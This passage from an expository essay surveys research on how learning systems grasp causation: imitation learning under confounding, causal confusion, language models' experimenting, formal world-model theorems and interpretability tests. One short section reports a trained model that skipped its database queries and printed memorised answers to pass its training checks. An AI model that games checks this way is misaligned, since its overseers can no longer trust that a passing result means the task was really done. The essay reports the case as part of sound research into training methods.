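Finally, the researchers turned the wand game into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters whose only training was predicting the next word. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the feature that mattered was always one of the same two, say colour or shape. Chinchilla then played a round in which texture mattered. It could find the right feature only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

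The researchers made this fairly easy by selecting examples that worked well for the first two features and having Chinchilla pick its actions from a list. Still, nobody had trained it by letting it act, so whatever it knew about experimenting must have come from text.

Chinchilla's adjustable numbers stay the same throughout the game, and its discoveries exist only in the text in front of it. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of exploring isn't curiosity, because a curious agent improves its predictions about its surroundings by interacting with them and keeps the improvement afterwards. It is reasonable to want this from an artificial scientist, but finding out how one panel works takes only a record of the tests so far and the ability to reason from it.

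### Mistaking a guess for evidence

Imitating an expert can also fail badly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, which don't show what the expert knew, learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always gets the prize.

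This is correct as a prediction about the expert. But suppose the model now has to play. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, in line with the recordings. If it then treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it infers that the prize is certain to be in the box it picked, when the real chance is a half.

The location of the prize is a confounder because it determines both which box the expert opens and what the expert finds there. The model's own choice doesn't depend on the location, so its probability of finding the prize in box 1 is P(prize | do(open box 1)), which is 1/2, and not P(prize | open box 1), which is 1.

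Another of their examples shows how the mistake can grow. A slot machine has five levers. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The imitator knows all these numbers but not which lever is best, so it starts by giving each lever a 20% chance of being the best. It pulls lever 3 and wins nothing.

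Suppose it treats this pull as if the expert had made it. If lever 3 is the best, the chance of somebody pulling it and losing is 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15. If some other particular lever is the best, the chance is 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.075. The probability that lever 3 is the best is now

0.15 / (0.15 + 4 × 0.075) = 1/3

so *losing* has made the imitator more confident in lever 3.

The remedy is to treat the pull as an intervention. The imitator chose lever 3 without knowing anything about it, so the pull itself is no evidence, and the 0.6 and 0.1 drop out. Only the result counts:

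0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) = 1/13, or about 8%.

The gap widens if the imitator keeps pulling lever 3 and losing.

| Losses in a row on lever 3 | Belief that lever 3 is best, treating pulls as the expert's | Belief that lever 3 is best, treating pulls as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

The reasoning in the middle column would be good for somebody watching the expert, because a person who knows the machine and keeps pulling a losing lever probably has a reason. The imitator has no such reason, but it treats its own repeated pulls as if an expert had made them.

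Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each method. When the imitator treated its own pulls as evidence, it got stuck on a wrong lever in two of the three runs. In one of those two, it pulled lever 3 nineteen times and won five times in all. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end of every run.

They think the same thing can happen to a chatbot. In the text it learned from, people who state what is on a menu usually know. If the chatbot guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, and then reads its own sentence as though such a person had written it, it treats its own guess as evidence about the menu. The problem is small when the conversation reveals the hidden fact, for example because somebody pasted in the menu.

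To train a model that avoids the mistake, they propose letting it act while the expert is available:

1. The model predicts what the expert would do next.
2. It chooses its own action using that prediction and sees the result.
3. The expert says what they would have done.
4. The training program corrects the prediction towards the expert's answer, without penalising the action that the model took.

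The model's own guesses now appear in its training history, where they carry no information about the hidden fact, so the model learns not to rely on them.

Recordings alone can't provide this training. If the expert pulled lever 2 and the model would have pulled lever 3, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The researcher can't switch to another recording that starts with lever 3, because the best lever may have been different in that one. More recordings don't help, so Ortega and colleagues conclude that, in general, demonstrations are not enough to train a model to imitate an expert in this way. They consider building in the necessary assumptions about hidden facts an open problem.

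Lampinen and colleagues nevertheless succeeded with recordings alone, seemingly because their expert didn't know the answer at the start, unlike the expert in the slot-machine example, who already knows the best lever. Their expert begins by testing the five variables in an order that has nothing to do with the graph, so those actions contain no hidden knowledge for an imitator to misread, and everything the expert uses afterwards is visible in the recording. A demonstrator who doesn't yet know the answer may therefore be better at teaching somebody how to find things out than one who does.

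### The brake light on the dashboard

An imitator can also go wrong because it has too much information. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine training a network to drive from recordings of a human driver. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an excellent guide to braking, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the network waits for the light before braking, but the light comes on only when the network brakes. A second network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians in front of the car, and it drives well.

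De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, though it is more commonly known as causal confusion. Testing the network on further recordings doesn't reveal the problem, because the human is still driving in those and the light still coincides with braking. In a driving study they cite, by Wang and colleagues, a network given the car's recent path predicted the driver's actions better than one without it, but had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in simple video games such as Pong by displaying the player's previous action on the screen.

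Their solution uses interventions. They train a single network that can work with any selection of its inputs hidden. With two inputs, the pedestrian and the light, the network can act as four different drivers. They then either let each one drive to find out which selection of visible inputs earns the most reward, or ask an expert what to do in the situations where the drivers disagree most. Both methods give the learner information that the recordings didn't contain.

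The problem remains "a standing hazard of imitation learning", according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper. One recent example is the copycat problem, in which a robot that can see its own history learns to repeat its previous action. The paper says each version of the problem has needed either its own fix or the more burdensome remedy of asking an expert during training.

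### How language models experiment

Language models learn about experiments mostly from text written by adults, and may pick up adults' bad habits along with the good ones. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models a text version of the blicket detector with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. Some machines switched on with either blicket, while others needed both. The models had up to 32 steps to test objects before they had to say which were blickets.

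All the models did worse with eight objects, and also when the machine needed both blickets. A program that always chose the most informative step solved both kinds of machine every time, so machines that need both blickets aren't inherently harder for an ideal experimenter. Some leading models of the time narrowed down the possibilities more slowly than a program that acted at random.

To separate choosing tests from interpreting them, the researchers gave the models the results of the ideal program's tests. Every model improved on the machines that needed both blickets, so poorly chosen tests had been part of the problem. But all except DeepSeek's reasoning model still fell well short of a perfect score, so most also had trouble drawing the right conclusion.

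In another test, the models saw evidence that a machine needed both blickets, followed by ambiguous results with new objects. Most of the models still assumed that one blicket was enough. Adults had made the same assumption in an earlier study, but four-year-olds had not. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models inherited this bias from human text. The researchers reduced it by having a model list many possible explanations, treat them as equally likely, and choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. Newer models may need less help, at least with four objects, since GPT-5 solved most of the machines of this kind that Samiei and colleagues gave it.

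A model trained on the rules of good experimenting can also fail to follow them. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, October 2026) asked models to discover hidden equations by setting variables and observing the result. Without examples or guidance, the models it analysed changed one variable at a time in only about 22% of their tests, though their training text surely included that advice. Step-by-step guidance raised the figure to about 92%. It also raised the share of equations solved by Llama-70B, the best of the open models, from 12.6% to 24.7%.

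The guidance included telling the model whether its answer was right, but this feedback alone brought Llama-70B's score to only 13.2%. All seven models in this study, including GPT-4o, are old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Strange physics in a glass room

In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, from the same month, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave current models a tougher test. They put each model in a simulated glass room with balls and boxes and invited it to explore. Unlike in most such tests, they didn't tell the models that there was anything to discover. In 14 of the 15 rooms, they had secretly changed one law of physics. In one room, for example, two balls rose into the air whenever they were close together. The models could push and throw things, and design apparatus such as a pendulum or a weighing platform.

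A run counted as a discovery only if the model described the law correctly and its experiments supported every claim in its report. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports met the evidence requirement.

At its best, GPT-6 Astra designed good experiments. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. They could have been swapping colours, or each could have been flipping to the other colour. To test this, the model collided two red balls, which would stay red if balls swapped colours and turn blue if they flipped. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

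In another room, a red ball unexpectedly started to move while GPT-6 Astra was preparing a different test. The model postponed the test to investigate and found the hidden law. Gemini 3.7 Flash encountered something similar and carried on with its plan.

Yang and colleagues then varied GPT-6 Astra's circumstances. The two rows about turn limits come from a separate pair of runs.

| Condition | Found the correct law | Made a discovery | Average turns used |
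|---|---|---|---|
| Could build apparatus | 19.0% | 16.7% | 39.3 |
| Could not build apparatus | 4.8% | 4.8% | 38.7 |
| Limit of 100 turns | 16.7% | 16.7% | 42.2 |
| Limit of 500 turns | 14.3% | 14.3% | 41.4 |
| Told that laws might differ, and given a clue | 31.0% | 28.6% | 30.9 |

Being able to build apparatus apparently helped a lot: GPT-6 Astra found eight correct laws with it and two without. But the percentages are based on only three runs in each altered room, so luck could explain part of the difference. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the reports, which is also a reason for some caution.

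The extra turns made no difference because GPT-6 Astra didn't use them. It stopped after about 40 turns under either limit, sometimes with questions unanswered. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in other interactive tasks. Models explored too little, often did much worse than simple rules for when to explore, and gained little from a bigger budget.

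The clue helped more than the extra turns, which suggests that much of the difficulty is realising that something needs investigating. Most of the recorded experiments a model can learn from begin after someone has decided what to investigate.

### Does practice make a difference?

GPT-6 Astra's results can't show how much a model can learn passively, because leading models no longer learn only from text. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as the central way language models learn from feedback from their environment. Chinchilla was a much cleaner case because it learned only from text. To find out what practice adds, researchers have to compare copies of the same model trained with and without it.

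Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, compared two ways of training models in eight simulated environments, with tasks such as using websites and finding the way around a house. One copy of each model learned only by imitating experts. At each step in an expert's recording, the researchers had the other copy try several different actions and recorded what happened. If it entered an invalid date on a flight-booking site, for instance, it got an error message. In one version of the method, the model first learned to predict these results and then to imitate the expert.

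This approach combines interaction with labelled supervision, and it fills the gap that Barto and Dietterich saw in the highway recordings. The models that had tried things out did better than those trained by pure imitation in all eight environments, and on tasks unlike the ones in training. In some cases they matched pure imitation while using half as much expert data or less.

But those models also had up to ten times as many recorded actions to learn from as the experts supplied. Recordings of somebody else's mistakes might have helped them just as much.

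In *EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the model practises by solving puzzles. A program runs a random series of operations on a database and shows the model only the final result. The model has to explore the database and find operations that give the same result. To stop it from just printing the answer it was shown, the researchers run its solution on altered copies of the database, where the answer is different.

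Practice raised a Qwen3.5 model's score on new puzzles from 28.1 to 46.1. Without the altered copies, the model stopped consulting the database and just printed the answers. Like the brake light, these answers fitted the training data perfectly but were useless when conditions changed, and the model's score fell to 16.8.

The practice carried over to ordinary work. Liu and colleagues gave the same further training to models that had practised and to copies that hadn't. Those that had practised did over 9% better on average at analysing data, though they hadn't practised on the databases used in the tests. *GlyphBench* (2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning on 100 games and other interactive tasks improved a model's performance on separate reasoning problems more than training on mathematics or code did.

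These gains, though, are in gathering information and reasoning about it, and looking things up in a database doesn't reveal what causes what. Cooper and Velasquez trained a small language model on interventions in a simulated system of five variables. At each step, the model proposed four interventions, a program worked out how much could be learned from each, and training made the model more likely to propose the best and less likely to propose the worst.

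Without being told to, the model came to make 99.8% of its interventions on the two causes of a collider. Their combined effect was the hardest part of the system to learn. The remaining error in what the model learned about the system averaged 0.92, compared with 2.10 when random proposals replaced the trained model's.

That comparison shows that the trained model's proposals were better than random ones, but not how good its proposals were before training, when it had learned only from text. The researchers also gave it the correct causal graph, so it had to learn only how each cause acted and how strongly, not what caused what. A more direct test could use a yoked control, as psychologists do with people. One copy of a model would train on its own experiments and another on recordings of the same experiments, and both would then investigate a new system.

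## How can one tell whether a system grasps causation?

Researchers comparing two copies of a model need more than correct answers to judge which one understands causes better. Several models scored above 90 on Corr2Cause but did far worse when the variables were renamed.

A barometer is a convenient test case because it predicts storms without causing them. Suppose air pressure is low on half of all days (the numbers here are invented). The needle reads "low" on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days. A storm follows 80% of low-pressure days and no other days. Storms therefore follow 40% of all days, 72% of days with a low reading and 8% of days with a high one.

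### Five tests for one barometer

The easiest test is to ask the system whether one thing causes another, such as whether a low barometer reading causes storms. A system that correctly says no may only have memorized the answer, which appears in many textbooks.

A harder test is to ask about an intervention that is new to the system, since it could have stored the result of a familiar one. If somebody turns the barometer's needle to "low" with a screwdriver, for reasons unrelated to the weather, the chance of a storm is still 40%. A system that has learned only the correlation will answer 72%.

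If a barometer needle read "low" yesterday and a storm came, one counterfactual question is whether the storm would still have come if somebody had held the needle at "high". It would have, because the needle doesn't affect the weather. A system that knows only the average results of experiments would estimate a 40% chance of a storm, which ignores the fact that yesterday was stormy.

Nobody can check the answers to counterfactual questions. Suppose low-pressure days come in three hidden types, which have no influence on the needle. On 60% of these days a storm comes whatever the needle reads, on 20% only if it reads "low", and on 20% only if it reads "high". Storms still follow 80% of low-pressure days, so every log and every experiment looks the same as before. But now there is a one-in-four chance that holding the needle at "high" would have prevented yesterday's storm. People reject this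 model because they know how barometers work, and an examiner who marks "yes" as correct relies on the same knowledge.

Another test is to change the conditions. Suppose the needle develops a fault that jams it at "low" on half of all days, at random. A storm now follows only 51% of low readings. A system with a causal model can work out the new percentage if it is told about the fault, by changing only the part of the model that describes the needle. But a system might cope with one shift and fail at another, as CSIvA did when the type of equation changed.

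Finally, if one of a network's internal states represents air pressure, researchers can copy that state from a day with a high reading into a day with a low one. The storm forecast should drop from 72% to 8%, while the network's output for the needle reading should still be "low".

| Test | Right answer | Answer from correlation alone | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a low reading cause storms? | No | Yes | A stored sentence |
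| Chance of a storm if somebody turns the needle to "low" | 40% | 72% | A stored result |
| Would yesterday's storm have come with the needle held at "high"? | Yes | Probably not (8%) | A rule that instruments never matter |
| Chance of a storm after a low reading, when the needle jams on half of days | 51% | 72% | A system that copes only with this fault |
| Copy in the internal state for high pressure | Forecast falls, reported reading stays | Both change together | A system that matches only on the swaps somebody tried |

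### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

Success under one shift proves little, but *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that a decision-making agent must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces its data if its regret stays low across a large enough set of shifts. Regret is how much worse the agent does on average than the best possible policy.

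The theorem makes these assumptions:

1. The agent's decision doesn't affect anything else that matters to its score. A sailor who decides whether to go out doesn't change the weather.
2. No single policy is best in every version of the environment. Otherwise the agent could ignore the shifts.
3. The agent does well under every *local* intervention, which changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Forcing the needle to "low" is one example. It must also do well when chance decides which of several such interventions takes place.
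4. The agent knows which shift has occurred.

The proof is a procedure for recovering the causal model from the agent's decisions. For example, the agent could be a sailor who scores 1 for sailing in good weather, −1 for sailing into a storm and 0 for staying in the harbour. The sailor's best policy is to sail whenever the chance of a storm is below half.

An examiner, who knows these scores, wants to find out what the sailor's choices imply about turning the needle to "low". The examiner announces a lottery. With probability q, somebody turns the needle to "low" and does nothing else. Otherwise, somebody turns the needle to "low" and also makes a storm happen (this is a thought experiment). If s is the chance of a storm in the first case, the overall chance is

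s × q + 1 × (1 − q)

which equals one half when q = 0.5 / (1 − s). The true value of s is 0.4, so a perfect sailor stays in when q is below 83% and sails when it is above. The examiner tries different values of q, finds where the sailor's decision changes, and solves for s.

The examiner then does the same with the needle forced to "high". The decision changes at 83% again, so the needle has no effect on storms. Similar lotteries give a storm chance of 80% when the pressure is forced low and zero when it is forced high, so pressure does affect storms. A sailor who confused a forced reading with an ordinary one would put s at 72% and never leave the harbour, even when q was 100%. The sailor would lose an average of 0.2 points a day this way, so their regret would not be low.

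The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the direct causes of the score to *their* causes. With zero regret, it recovers the whole causal graph upstream of the score and all the probabilities for almost all decision tasks. A little regret makes the result slightly inaccurate. If the sailor's regret is at most 0.02, for example, the decision changes between 82% and 85%, and the examiner's estimate of s lies between 39% and 41%. Richens and Everitt prove that the error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, though the procedure may miss weak causes. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model has enough information to achieve low regret.

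The theorem leaves open how the agent learned the model, because Richens and Everitt specify only which policy the agent follows after each shift. The sailor might have run experiments, read a book about the weather or trained on labelled examples from thousands of harbours. But the training must have contained enough information to settle the causal questions. If a learner's data and assumptions fit two causal graphs that call for different decisions, no training method will make it robust to every shift.

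### Does the agent contain the model?

The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* praises the result but makes two criticisms. One is that real agents have to notice that something has changed, whereas the theorem's agent is given that information. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that coping with an *unknown* shift is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it from its senses alone must also have learned the causal model. This answers the criticism logically, but it also means that even fewer real agents will meet the condition.

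The other, more serious criticism is that the term "world model" suggests a part of the agent's mind that it consults, while the theorem is only about behaviour. The examiner chooses the variables in the causal graph that the procedure returns. An examiner who questioned the same person once about sodium and blood pressure and again about diet and life expectancy would get two different graphs, and it would be odd to say that both were literally in the person's head. The post suggests that the procedure reveals the causal beliefs implied by an agent's choices, which seems the right interpretation.

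The first assumption, that an agent's actions don't affect its environment, ruled out most of what robots do, since robots move things around. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removed this assumption by proving a similar result for agents whose actions do affect their environment.

### Many goals in one world

Richens, Everitt and two colleagues later proved a theorem about an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025, *General agents contain world models*). The environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe, and the agent can get from any state to any other. According to the theorem, the agent's policy determines an approximate model of what each action does in each state.

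The proof again uses forced choices. Suppose a needle sometimes sticks, and tapping the glass frees it 80% of the time. The examiner asks the agent to tap a stuck needle 100 times and free it either at most k times or more than k times. The agent must commit to one of these outcomes with its first action. A capable agent will choose "more than k" when k is 60 and "at most k" when k is 95, and the examiner can estimate how often tapping works from the value of k at which the agent switches.

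If P is the true probability, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 19 percentage points for goals of 11 steps and 6 points for goals of 101 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

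The procedure was tested on agents in a made-up environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. The agents had learned passively, from records of random interventions in the environment, and that was enough to give them a model of what actions do.

Pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with new conditions. An agent might know exactly how likely each combination of pressure and needle reading is tomorrow, given today's combination and its own action. It could then plan for any goal without knowing whether the pressure moves the needle or the needle changes the pressure. It would need to know that only if somebody interfered with the pressure or the needle. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the result to agents that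 act partly at random and do well only on average, and proves related results for agents that can't observe everything. It also proves that even perfect knowledge of what actions do doesn't, in general, settle counterfactual questions, as in the example of the three hidden types of day.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

The theorems apply only to agents that do well under very demanding conditions. A model that predicts well in ordinary conditions may contain something quite different, as *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) showed with planets. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

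Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To test whether the transformer had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further on a small number of true forces and had it predict the rest. A physicist who knows the law would need only a few examples to work out what the numbers are, but the transformer's predictions were poor.

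The researchers then had a program search for the formula that best described the transformer's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) but not on distance. The same search found the correct law all five times from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the test was feasible.

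Vafa and colleagues also trained models on the board game Othello. The models nearly always chose legal moves, but when the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had learned what it needed to choose legal moves. That learning still helped on the new task of judging which player had more pieces, where a transformer trained on Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. A model can therefore apply much of what it learned to a new problem even if it doesn't use the board as a physicist would use a law.

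Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit model had failed. It had received positions as numbered bins, 7,000 for each coordinate, so it had to learn during training that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training. They then varied how many past positions the transformer received and checked which quantities they could decode from its internal states.

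| Positions the transformer could see | How well its states encoded the force (R²) | How well they encoded the shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

When the transformer could use many past positions, it seems to have fitted an ellipse and followed it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. With only two positions, it computed the force, which it needed because the next position is roughly twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to the force. The transformer that fitted ellipses predicted better over long periods because noise affected it less.

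So in this case the model with less of the physics would have done better on a test of prediction. The other model should do better after an intervention. If a passing rocket nudged the planet, 100 old positions would describe an orbit that no longer existed, but the transformer could still use the force to predict where the planet was going. Liu and colleagues speculate that grasping the mechanism lets a model handle situations far outside its training, but these experiments don't test that.

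### Swapping a network's internal states

Finding a quantity inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. A method called causal abstraction tests this by intervening on the network itself. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of how the network might be solving its task, and guesses which internal states play the part of each variable. The test then has three steps:

1. Run the network on one input and save the state that is supposed to stand for a variable.
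2. Run it on another input, but replace that state with the saved one.
3. Make the same replacement in the simple model and see whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements on which the network and the simple model agree. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network with two true-or-false inputs. It gives the right output for all four combinations, so it would pass an ordinary test. But there are 16 ways to pair a combination with a source for the replacement, and two variables to replace, which makes 32 tests. The network disagrees with the simple model on six of them, so it scores 26/32, or 81.25%, which shows that it gets the right answers in a different way from the simple model.

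Other networks match a causal model exactly. A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses training to search for the right combination. It reports scores of 100%, including for a variable that represents whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies the method to the language model Alpaca, using a causal model that checks a lower and an upper limit separately.

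This is stronger evidence than any list of answers because it shows how the network reaches them. But the theory doesn't specify which replacements to try, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out, so a perfect score covers only the replacements that were tested. Another limitation is that the method reveals the causal structure of the network, which may have little to do with the causal structure of the weather. For example, a network could perfectly match a simple model in which needles cause storms.

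In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman similarly warns that causal graphs extracted from models built for prediction will often omit confounders or be wrong, however accurate the predictions are. Buijsman still considers the graphs a useful starting point for new explanations.

Some agents have a part that their designers built to predict the results of actions, which makes their internal workings easier to inspect. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three designs on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. They had each agent predict its future internal states from a list of actions, then compared the predictions with the states it reached when it observed the results. Agents that learned from camera images could earn high rewards with poor predictions. When the researchers removed the parts of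 one design, TD-MPC2, that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the predictions alone, performance on the pendulum fell sharply, so the other parts had been making up for the bad predictions. For a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward and prediction accuracy were not significantly correlated across tasks (−0.11).

This experiment does not contradict the theorem about goals, because the theorem applies to agents that can pursue many long goals in the same environment, and these agents had only one goal in each environment. The theorem also allows the information to be anywhere in the agent, including the parts that the researchers removed. The experiment does show that high reward on a single task is very weak evidence that an agent can predict the effects of its actions.

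### The stored table and the man from the swamp

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation without any intelligence of its own. Its programmers have stored in it every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on whether they are sensible.

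A table like this would pass the first four barometer tests. It would also satisfy the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem, because a table that lists the best decision for every shift has no regret. An examiner could therefore recover the whole causal model from it. But looking up an answer in a table involves no reasoning, and most people would hesitate to say that the table understood storms.

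The usual reply to Block is that nobody could build the machine, because the table would be far too big. A table of answers to causal questions grows quickly with the number of variables. In an experiment on on/off variables, the experimenter can leave each variable alone, force it on or force it off. Three variables therefore allow 3³, or 27, combinations, and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. But if each of the twenty has at most two direct causes, a causal model needs at most 80 probabilities to predict the results of all these experiments. A system that correctly predicts randomly chosen experiments on many variables must have found some way of compressing the table. A small test, such as one on three variables, can't show this, because the system could have memorised every result.

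David Freeborn (2026) proposes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a system understands a property of its subject if it contains an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the subject and supports reliable predictions. A pattern counts as real if describing it takes less space than listing the data and if it predicts better than chance. A table that only lists the data doesn't compress it, so by this definition the table has no understanding. Understanding increases by degrees from such a table to a compact model that works in a wide range of conditions.

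Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often understand things in this sense, but that their understanding is "fractured". It consists of many pieces that each work locally, in terms that don't match the subject's natural variables, rather than a few principles that work everywhere. The orbit model with its five laws of gravity fits this description. However, a system could meet the definition without grasping causation. A network that predicts storms from the needle, for example, has found a real and compact regularity. Freeborn accepts that meeting the definition may not be enough for scientific understanding that involves causes and mechanisms.

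Block's objection is about how a machine produces its answers now. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson asked whether the past matters too. In his thought experiment, lightning kills him in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and greets Davidson's friends. Davidson argued that Swampman doesn't recognise them, since he has never met them. He also argued that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by his words, because thoughts and words get their content partly from past dealings with the things they are about.

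Swampman would pass all five barometer tests, including the internal one. He would say that turning the needle does nothing, and he would fix the lamp and the buzzer. If he still doesn't grasp causation, then grasping it makes no difference to anything he can do, and it is hard to see why anyone building or using a machine should care. Davidson could reply that a forged banknote nobody will ever detect is still a forgery, even though it buys as much as a real one.

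The case differs for each thing a learner might acquire. Swampman has the skill of finding causes, because having a skill means being able to do something. He probably doesn't *know* that smoking causes cancer, because his brain fits the facts by pure luck. Whether he has the concept of cause depends on whether Davidson is right about content. Reid's theory that the idea comes from effort and Hume's theory that it comes from habit don't settle this, because they explain only how people actually get the idea.

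A network trained on causal labels is in a better position than Swampman because its internal states, like a language model's words, have a history that includes people who knew about the things they concern. Davidson's argument therefore gives little reason to deny that such a network could grasp causes. Block's argument is a reason to examine how the network works inside.

A high score on a test of causal reasoning is weaker evidence of understanding if the system may have learned the answers from text than if it had to discover them by experiment.

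### Would people pass?

No person meets the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To make good decisions straight away, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. Many doctors could do this for some treatments, but nobody could do it for every possible change to every variable that matters to a patient.

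This doesn't show that doctors lack causal models. The theorem implies that an agent that copes with every shift must have such a model, but an agent that has one may still do badly. Richens and colleagues mention planning errors as one reason, and people also get tired, forget things and misread the question. Passing a hard test is therefore much stronger evidence that a system has a causal model than failing is evidence that it lacks one.

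People fail tests of causal understanding even on simple systems. The two-year-olds who expected the toy plane to start didn't think of starting it themselves, so they passed a test of prediction but failed one of intervention. Students who had read that two causes were independent tended to treat them as related. A third of the adults who chose their own tests on the nexiom machine failed to work out a conjunctive rule. Many people who know that adjusting a barometer can't stop a storm might still be puzzled when a barometer in the mountains, where the air is thinner, indicates storms in every kind of weather.

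Kepler would have failed the test that Vafa and colleagues gave their transformer. He could predict where Mars would be, but without Newton's law he could not have filled in the missing forces. He did believe that the sun drove the planets round by a force that weakened with distance. A causal model of his view would correctly include an arrow from the sun to the planets' motion, but its equation for the force would be wrong.
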